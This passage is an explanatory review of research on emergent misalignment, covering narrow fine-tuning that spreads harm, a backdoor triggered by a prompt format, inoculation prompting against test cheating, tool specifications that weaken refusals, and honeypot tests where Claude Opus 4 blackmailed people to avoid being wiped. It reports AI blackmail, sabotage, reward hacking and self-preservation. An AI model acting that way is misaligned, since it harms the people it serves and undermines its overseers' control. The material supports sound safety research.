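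The earlier calculation with two rules also works for characters. Suppose the odds of a malicious character to a careful one start at 1 to 999. The malicious character gives insecure code in response to an ordinary request with probability 0.9, and the careful one does so with probability 0.1. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds by 9, so after four examples they are 6,561 to 999, or 87% in favor of the malicious character. Both characters can also answer medical questions, so the model's medical advice changes even though no example mentioned medicine. If the user asks for vulnerable code for a class, both characters will probably supply it, so the odds hardly change, which would explain the control. Real fine-tuning takes far more examples, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

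To look for such characters inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate directions, each active on only a few inputs. They searched 2.1 million directions in three steps:

1. They measured how much each direction's activity rose after fine-tuning on bad answers, and kept 1,000 candidates.
2. They added each candidate to the original model's activations, to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models' activations, to see whether it suppressed misalignment.
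3. They looked at which texts activated the ten directions with the strongest effects.

The strongest direction, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other nine directions relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

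The second step makes this evidence causal, though it doesn't prove that fine-tuning works only through these directions. A single villain persona also wouldn't explain the results, because models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations.

A later experiment by Betley and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues describe, shows that training examples can cause broad misalignment without demonstrating any harmful act. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The questions for those 90 answers all asked for an unusual format. The model behaved normally unless a prompt used that format, in which case it took on Hitler's persona and became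 broadly misaligned.

### Rewarding good behavior in one domain

If bad behavior can spread from one domain to others, good behavior might too. OpenAI tested this in June 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations to test these traits in twelve domains, from health and law to games and creative writing. Each conversation came with criteria for judging the response, and the reward was based on those criteria.

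These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mix. A baseline model had the same amount of training on the standard mix alone. The model trained on the traits did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations that were independent of the trait data. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

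In another version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Four of the results are below. Higher scores mean better behavior.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
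| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |

The difference in general misalignment could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. In the accompanying blog post, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) say the result initially surprised them. A model trained on the traits without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. Both models had seen the same variety of situations, so variety alone didn't produce the gains.

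Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The model trained on the traits refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. When the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused, the average gain over 20 evaluations was still 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of those evaluations directly test the trained traits. The average gain on the other thirteen was about 0.06, and on the tests for scheming and for deception in written reasoning it was practically zero.

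The paper compares training on all twelve domains, on all except health and science, and on health alone, but it doesn't systematically vary the number of domains or traits. The averages of 9.1 and 11.3 points come from different sets of evaluations, so they don't show whether twelve domains work better than one. Health is also a broad domain, and the standard 95% of the training data covered many other tasks in every version.

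Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good behavior would survive harmful fine-tuning. After training on bad medical advice, the score of the model with beneficial traits fell by 0.08 on the general misalignment evaluation, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. On the alignment questions, the drops were 0.07 and 0.46. But the comparison model had not gone through any of this reinforcement learning, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general.

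A test with harmful prompts is more informative because it used the matched baseline. Telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the average score on five health evaluations by 0.25 for the baseline but only 0.12 for the other model.

### What variety and personas each predict

Insecure-code examples fit both "be malicious" and "write insecure code". On the variety account, the outcome depends on which rule is easier for the model to learn. The persona account suggests that the broad rule is often easier, because the model already represents malicious characters. So far the two accounts are compatible, and both allow narrow data to produce broad behavior.

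The two explanations differ on where misbehavior should appear and how more data should affect it. If fine-tuning switches the model to another character, misbehavior should be about equally likely on any question that gives it an opening, and training on a second domain should add little. If coverage matters, misbehavior should become rarer as questions become less like the training data, and adding examples of good behavior on other kinds of questions should keep it from spreading to them.

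In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's activations for each of 822 user prompts were from its average activations for the training data, before fine-tuning the model on that data. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how predictable single answers are, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from the best network layer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterward.

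Li and colleagues did not find the same pattern in models that were simply told to be evil. The correlation averaged −0.08 across four models, but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. Fine-tuning on insecure code therefore does something different from a complete change of character, although characters could still be part of the explanation if the prompt affects how much each one influences the response.

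Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned a separate model on harmful answers from each of the twelve combinations and tested each model on all twelve. Misalignment carried over more strongly to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. For instance, a model trained on bad medical advice tends to be more misaligned when giving financial advice than when summarizing medical text. A training set that covers twelve topics only through requests for advice may therefore provide less coverage than it appears to.

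In a second experiment, the same researchers trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two acceptable kinds of answer, and the second was a harmless stand-in for misalignment. Fine-tuning the model to give the second kind in one domain changed its answers in others too, so behavior can spread this way without villains in the pretraining text. On the hardest task, raising the share of the second kind in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread to other domains from about 7% to 15%, but on the easiest task it made little difference.

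### How the data and questions change the measured spread

Many studies measure emergent misalignment with the same eight questions, such as how to make money quickly, and report the share of misaligned answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and excluded test items from the domain of the training data. If a behavior's rate is r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, their measure of the change is

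Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, covers half of the possible increase, so Δ is 0.5.

Averaged over all datasets and behaviors, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size did not explain the differences. Qwen's result may reflect the fine-tuning method, which left part of its unusual architecture unchanged. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

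The choice of questions could hide the effect completely. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the usual eight questions, yet Δ for discrimination was 0.18. This rate correlates with the overall size of the change (0.84), but it doesn't show which behaviors changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference in any one behavior was typically 0.28. The training runs used one random seed each, so some of these differences might not recur with another seed.

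Some questions also leave more room for a harmful answer than others. For example, it is easier to give harmful financial advice than to write a harmful summary of a mathematical passage. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate prompts for this in advance, and the prompts rated as leaving more room drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in another format while keeping the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code that returns the same advice. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A dataset's topic is therefore a poor predictor of how far its effects will spread.

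### Keeping narrow training narrow

Mixing examples of good behavior into the narrow data can leave misalignment that appears only under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, misaligned answers to the usual questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in training.

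The ordinary conversations are evidence against "be malicious everywhere" but not against "be malicious when the prompt looks like code". The same thing happened with recipes. When 20% of the training recipes were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish, GPT-4o answered the usual questions safely but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

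Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers from the same domain, so the model had no such cue. Broad misalignment then appeared on ordinary questions when 25% of the health answers were wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. A standard test can at least detect this kind of failure.

Less misalignment remains when training on good examples comes afterward. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

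Such repairs may be fast partly because of superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw one model recover after about 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths.

With *inoculation prompting*, developers instead add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompt of every bad training example and leave it out when people use the model. On the persona account, the instruction explains the bad answer, so training should change the model's default character less. The method lowers misalignment on ordinary tests, but Dubiński and colleagues found that other instructions could bring it back, even harmless ones such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". *Self-Modeling Interventions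 can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports better results from mixing in examples of the model describing itself.

Developers can also penalize the model for drifting from its original behavior. The training objective becomes

task loss + λ · KL(original model ‖ new model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a safe answer 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. If the safe share falls to 85%, the divergence is about 0.01. If it falls to 50%, the divergence is 0.37, so large changes cost far more than small ones.

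In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods for keeping a narrowly trained behavior from spreading. They trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice, as a stand-in for any behavior that developers want in only one setting, and used about 300 examples of good behavior to try to keep its other answers safe. Simply adding these examples to the training data didn't prevent the spread, and weighting them heavily enough to prevent it made the model worse at the intended task. Applying the divergence penalty to the same examples gave a better compromise, but preventing the spread still conflicted with learning the task.

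*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) also found that the penalty greatly reduced the spread, but that it hampered learning when the new task required behavior far from the original model's. Mixing in carefully selected safety data avoided this problem, and the paper recommends it as the best current method. The two papers may disagree because they used different safety data. Azarbal and colleagues used a small, general set for their main comparison, and a more diverse one worked better.

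In their second experiment, the researchers trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems, some of which asked it to confirm the user's answer. The user's answer was always correct in training, so agreeing worked as well as checking the arithmetic. The model became better at mathematics, but also more likely to agree with wrong answers, including answers about capital cities and medicine. The researchers then added examples that corrected users' mistakes about capital cities, but the model still agreed with wrong answers about greatest common divisors. It stopped only when the added examples corrected mistakes about greatest common divisors.

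## Chat safety training tested on agents

Safety training on conversations can fail to carry over to agentic tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and was then given safety training on chat prompts. Afterward, it behaved well in chat but not in agentic tasks. Dubiński and colleagues treat this as a case of the conditional misalignment they found in their own models.

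More chat prompts would probably not have helped, for the same reason that ordinary conversations left the insecure-code models misaligned under coding prompts. A developer can instead add safety training on agentic tasks or change what the model learns from cheating.

### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting takes the second approach by telling the model, only during training, that cheating is allowed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the method in reinforcement learning for its production models.

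Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) show the effect with harmless habits in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions written in Spanish and in all capital letters. A model trained on this data picks up both habits. But when every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

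The instruction has to describe the unwanted behavior. For the insecure-code data, a prompt stating that the model's code often contains a subtle error greatly reduced broad misalignment, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the error did not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose a model writes a cheating solution with probability p, where p is 0.05 after an ordinary prompt and 0.8 after a prompt that asks for one. The loss on a cheating example is the negative natural logarithm of p, which is 3.0 without the instruction and 0.2 with it. The push on the model's internal score for the cheating answer is 1 − p, which falls from 0.95 to 0.20.

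In inoculation, training examples of cheating include an instruction to cheat, so they fit the rule "cheat when told to" as well as they fit "cheat". This deliberately ties a bad behavior to one setting, whereas refusal training on chat does the same to a good behavior unintentionally.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on cheating itself. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programs that pass the one visible test by returning its expected answer but fail on other inputs. Adding an instruction to the training prompts to write such programs made the trained model cheat less and solve more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training even though every training example was a cheat, presumably because it had learned to follow the format and write valid code.

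In four of five settings, instructions that drew more of the bad behavior from the original model also inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But small changes in wording could matter. In a task where the user's answer was always right, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced later agreement with wrong answers, but it was much less effective with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

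Other instructions can still bring the bad behavior back. Dubiński and colleagues found that it came back less often when they trained the model on its own answers or included written reasoning, two conditions that resemble reinforcement learning, but neither removed it. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so their experiments don't measure what remains after Anthropic's version. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts are most likely to revive the behavior when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during inoculated training, and that this predicts revival better than similarity of wording does.

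General permission given in advance seems weaker than permission in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that present cheating on tests as compatible with good behavior, then rewarding it for cheating on coding problems. The documents did not prevent broad misalignment.

### How the tools are written down

Chat safety training can fail in agentic tasks even when the model hasn't learned to cheat. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. The model refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

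To find the cause, they added the parts of an agent's prompt one at a time and measured how well the refusal direction, computed from chat prompts, still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| With a description of the agent's role | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
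| With instructions for using tools as well | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| With tool specifications as well | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Same, specifications rewritten as plain text | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Same, specifications filled with invented words | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Tool specifications usually come in a structured data format with nested fields and brackets. Rewriting them as plain text restored most of the separation, even though the text still described what the tools could do. Replacing the meaningful words with invented ones restored little of it. A chat prompt of similar length scored much higher than the full agent prompt, so length isn't the main cause of the loss.

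Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use has repeatedly paired this format with taking action, which would make the format a cue to act. To avoid the cue without retraining, they first have the model judge the request with the tools described in plain text, and provide the usual specifications only if it judges the request safe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%.

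Safety reminders in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) also help, but they help some models more than others. Gupta and colleagues measured how often harmful requests that a model had refused in chat still led to an unsafe tool call. Adding a reminder lowered that rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

Safety training on text alone sometimes carries over to tool use. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. No training example contained a tool call. They measured how often each model fetched a web page to help with other harmful requests.

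The rate fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. All three still fetched the page in at least 94.9% of cases when the user only wanted a summary. The results for the other four models are unclear, because two stopped using the tool for harmless requests, one used it less and one produced garbled calls. Each model had only one training run. Still, the three successes show that refusals learned in chat can extend to tool calls without any training on tools.

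A model that rarely calls tools can still be unsafe. Before this training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers from memory to 65% of the rest. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports a related gap in models that control robots.

### Why Claude 4 blackmailed people

In all these tests, a user asks for something harmful and the model should decline. An agent can also do harm that nobody requested. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with such behavior, which it calls *agentic misalignment*, in its Claude models.

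They measured it with honeypot evaluations, staged situations that give the model an opportunity and a motive to do wrong. In one, the model works as an email agent whose goal is to serve American interests. It reads that the company is about to wipe it and that an employee involved in the wipe is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair or let the wipe go ahead. Two other evaluations offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of cases.

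Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behavior, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered such situations. They favor the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chat, with no tool use. When they ran a reduced version of the safety training on a smaller model, misalignment fell slightly and then leveled off early. If the training were rewarding the behavior, misalignment should have risen.

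The researchers think that a model without relevant training falls back on what it learned in pretraining, so it reads the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in that story would. In the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI another name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that some of its good behavior depended on the name. But misalignment was still fairly high under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

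### Similar situations, different answers

Training on examples of the missing situations reduced misalignment only modestly, which suggests that missing coverage was not the whole problem. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios much like the honeypots and had the model respond. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, roughly 30 million tokens, in which the model did not take the misaligned action. Average misalignment on the three honeypot evaluations fell from 22% to 15%.

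They then generated new answers with a system prompt that told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this prompt before training and again kept only the transcripts with good behavior. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation, while many of the old ones had ignored the bad option. Misalignment fell to about 3%.

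In the next dataset, which is less like the honeypots, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be allowed to act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Claude has no goal of its own to protect in these conversations and takes no action.

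| Fine-tuning data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, ordinary good behavior | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Honeypots, answers with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, user prompts not revised | – | 2% |
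| Advice, final answers not rewritten | – | 19% |

The advice data matched the largest honeypot set with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. In the blackmail test after this training, the model explained five options, including the threat, and settled on accepting the wipe as a legitimate company decision.

The last row of the table is evidence against attributing the advice data's success to its distance from the test. Claude produced each final answer by reviewing the whole conversation against the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and rewriting the response. Without this step, misalignment was 19%, barely below the starting rate, even though the conversations were still about advice. Revising the users' prompts, partly to remove repeated patterns, made no clear difference. None of these comparisons varies the number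 of different dilemmas, so they provide little evidence about the effect of that kind of variety.

These comparisons show that the quality of the answers matters a great deal, but it is harder to establish whether the reasons in the answers are responsible. The rewriting step could have changed the advice as well as the explanation. The honeypot comparison is cleaner because the model avoided the bait in both sets. Tests with 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't account for the difference. The answers could still differ in length or tone. In both comparisons, "reasoning" means the explanation in the model's visible answer, since the researchers had turned off its separate thinking stage.

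One variation almost reverses inoculation by putting an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved answers during training. The researchers report that this reduced misalignment further. In inoculation, the training examples show misbehavior that the prompt asked for, which leaves open how the model should behave without such an instruction. In this variation, the examples show good behavior despite the instruction, so they count against the rule "behave well unless told to be ruthless".

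### Evidence from another model

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit from giving reasons for rules. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived most of the rules from a single value. The three versions differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty.

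This doesn't directly contradict the Claude result, because Khursheed and colleagues varied the reasons in the constitution, while Kutasov and colleagues varied how fully the answers reasoned about a particular case. But the training also failed to reduce agentic misalignment. In the honeypot evaluation, two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third about as often. The trained versions cheated less than the original on single-turn writing and text tasks, but about as often on agentic coding problems. Good answers to questions about a constitution therefore don't reduce agentic misalignment in every model.

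Later reinforcement learning can strengthen or undo such training. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a smaller Claude model, using tasks that rewarded harmless behavior. Versions that began with better safety training (including training on documents about the constitution) still behaved more safely than the others afterward.

Khursheed and colleagues instead rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests and the constitution-trained versions to 60%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. Knowing the rules also made the constitution-trained models more likely to argue that the rules did not apply. They did this before 92% of their harmful answers, in one case because the weapon was small, compared with 34% for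 the original model. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

### Tools that the model never needs

One experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* changes variety much more directly. The researchers started from an early version of Sonnet 4 and trained it with reinforcement learning on harmful requests and attempts to get around refusals. The requests covered many topics, but most came without a system prompt or with only a short one. For some of the training tasks, they made two changes and left the user's message as it was:

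- They added definitions of tools, none of which was necessary or useful for the request.
- They wrote longer and more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable.

The model still only talked to a user and never had to carry out a task with the tools or act on its own. Even so, mixing these tasks with the simple ones made its honeypot score improve faster.

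The size of the effect is less clear. According to the introduction, the new tasks "substantially reduced agentic misalignment". The results section describes "a small but significant improvement" in the rate at which the model got better, and Anthropic's shorter account uses the same wording. Neither text gives a percentage. The more cautious description is probably safer, since it accompanies the data. But it concerns the speed of improvement, so it doesn't establish how much better the model would be after longer training.

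The work of Pan and colleagues suggests why unused tools could help. If tool specifications cue a model to act, then a refusal next to a tool specification fits the rule "refuse harm" but not "refuse harm when there are no tools". Decorrelating refusals from the absence of tools in this way takes very little extra work, because the developer can reuse every request.

But the experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The system prompts may account for much of the effect, because the honeypots also depend on long descriptions of a role and a goal. One would also expect a small effect if refusals are only part of what an agent needs. In the blackmail test, nobody makes a harmful request, so the model has to recognize for itself that one of its options is wrong.

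The measured contribution of this kind of variety looks modest compared with the effect of better answers, which reduced misalignment from 15% to 3% on similar scenarios. The comparison is loose, since one experiment used supervised fine-tuning and the other used reinforcement learning from a different starting point. Developers can also do both, and Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their methods add up.

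### Training on the decisions that matter most

If a developer worries that a model might resist being shut down or escape human control, there is a simple case for training it on high-stakes decisions directly. A model trained only on polite conversations has to extrapolate from them when it makes its most important choices. Adding a small share of examples about shutdown, sabotage and the use of power would require little extra training, and would show the model clearly what to do where a wrong guess does the most damage.

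Kutasov and colleagues accept this for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting around refusals, but object to it for agentic misalignment because they regard the honeypots as a sample of a much wider set of possible failures. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the honeypots and in 20% of other serious situations. Training on near copies of the honeypots might reduce the first figure to 1% and leave the second unchanged. The model would then be almost as dangerous as before, but the developer could no longer tell from the honeypot results.

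The results support the objection. Training on synthetic honeypots lowered the honeypot scores but did not reduce misalignment in an automated audit that covers many other kinds of bad behavior. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better on an older version of that audit than the models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of honeypots.

Production models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. But Haiku 4.5 had also trained on the synthetic honeypots, so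 its score is weaker evidence about its general behavior than the later models' scores are about theirs. Training on honeypots might also teach a model to recognize tests.

The objection is strongest against training on near copies of a test. It doesn't rule out training on other kinds of serious decisions. The advice data is an example, since many of its dilemmas involve violating norms or escaping oversight. The developer has to hold out a set of tests that differ from the training data in more than names and details, and replace them as models improve on them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new scenarios and found newer models from several companies sabotaging code, helping to conceal fraud and mislabeling data.

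## Cheese preferences and constitution documents: the same examples, different rules

The advice conversations improved Claude by changing the examples it learned from. Developers can also keep the same examples and change what the model learns before it sees them. In the two-rule calculation, this means changing the starting odds.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) does this during *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its Model Spec, a text describing how it should behave and why. It is then fine-tuned on example conversations.

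In their simplest experiment, the researchers used fine-tuning chats in which the assistant states cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences fit "prefer what is affordable" and "prefer what is American" equally well, and could also just be a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

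The first model preferred cheaper things in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents separated the two values, which more cheese chats of the same kind could not have done. Copies trained on the documents without the cheese chats showed the values less strongly, so the chats also contributed.

### How much the cheese contributes

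Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American whatever it learns next. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and separated this direct effect from a change in what the model learns from the cheese. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, they calculated

[T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)].

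A positive result means the documents have a larger effect when the cheese chats come after them. Of the twelve results (six models and two values), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the result was 0.16 for pro-American values and −0.04 for affordability, though the −0.04 could be due to chance.

The replication was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, and it used one training run per condition where Li and colleagues used four. Still, its results suggest that the documents shift a model's values more reliably than they change the rule it infers from the cheese examples.

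### Two percent of conflicting examples

Baines and colleagues found a clearer effect in a fictional world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Under one rule, the Charter, the dispatcher checks each crew's qualifications and then favors crews that have had less work. Under the other, it hires the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens that included documents about one rule or the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on the same 8,192 assignments, all of which had the same answer under both rules.

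When the rules later disagreed, the model with Charter documents followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the model with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that supported the opposite rule. Charter choices fell to 13% in the first model, and cheapest-crew choices fell to 46% in the second. In the main comparisons, models stayed sensitive to conflicting examples at every model size and amount of midtraining.

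The calculation with two rules shows why so few examples can matter. Suppose the documents put the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the Charter rule. If each conflicting assignment multiplies the odds of the profit rule by 9, four of them put the odds at about 6.6 to 1 in favor of the profit rule. Real training is less efficient, but every example that distinguishes the rules shifts the odds again after the documents have set them once.

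Ordinary conversation didn't reveal the change, because the Charter-trained model that now mostly ignored the Charter still recited and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed it.

### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were conversations with one question and one answer each. The test resembles the blackmail scenario used on Claude, but the email agent can leak data or endanger an employee.

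| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor these conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents alone did much worse than the combination. When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, they measured 3% for the combination on Qwen2.5 and 11% on Qwen3. The combination's advantage is therefore well supported on Qwen2.5, but on Qwen3 it may be only a few percentage points over the conversations with reasoning.

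The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen2.5, training on both matched training on conversations alone while using about one fortieth as many conversations. On Qwen3, it needed about one sixtieth as many without written reasoning, or one tenth as many with it. These ratios count only the conversations, not the added documents.

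The documents' advantage can disappear with enough training conversations. Training Qwen3 on many conversations with reasoning brought misalignment close to zero with or without the documents. The test can't show any difference beyond that point, so a harder test might still reveal a benefit.

Conflicting examples weakened the effect here too. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good answers in the Qwen2.5 conversations with answers that violated the spec. With 2% replaced, misalignment rose from 6% to 31% in the model that had trained on the documents. Misalignment was 65% in a model that hadn't, so the documents still helped. With 20% replaced, the model that had trained on the documents reached 67%, the same as before any of this training.

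### Reasons or more rules

A spec can give reasons for its rules or state the rules in more detail. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values behind them, and the third instead added enough subrules to match the second's length. The amount of training data was the same for each.

Both additions reduced misalignment. They also made the models less likely to reinterpret a safety rule as a justification for harm:

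| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B, rules misused | Qwen3-32B, rules misused |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Subrules add coverage because each one settles more cases in advance. Reasons worked better than subrules against this kind of misuse, perhaps because a model that has learned a rule's purpose is less able to twist its wording. Khursheed and colleagues found little benefit from reasons in gpt-oss-20b, so the advantage may depend on the model or on how the documents present the reasons.

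### Documents about Claude

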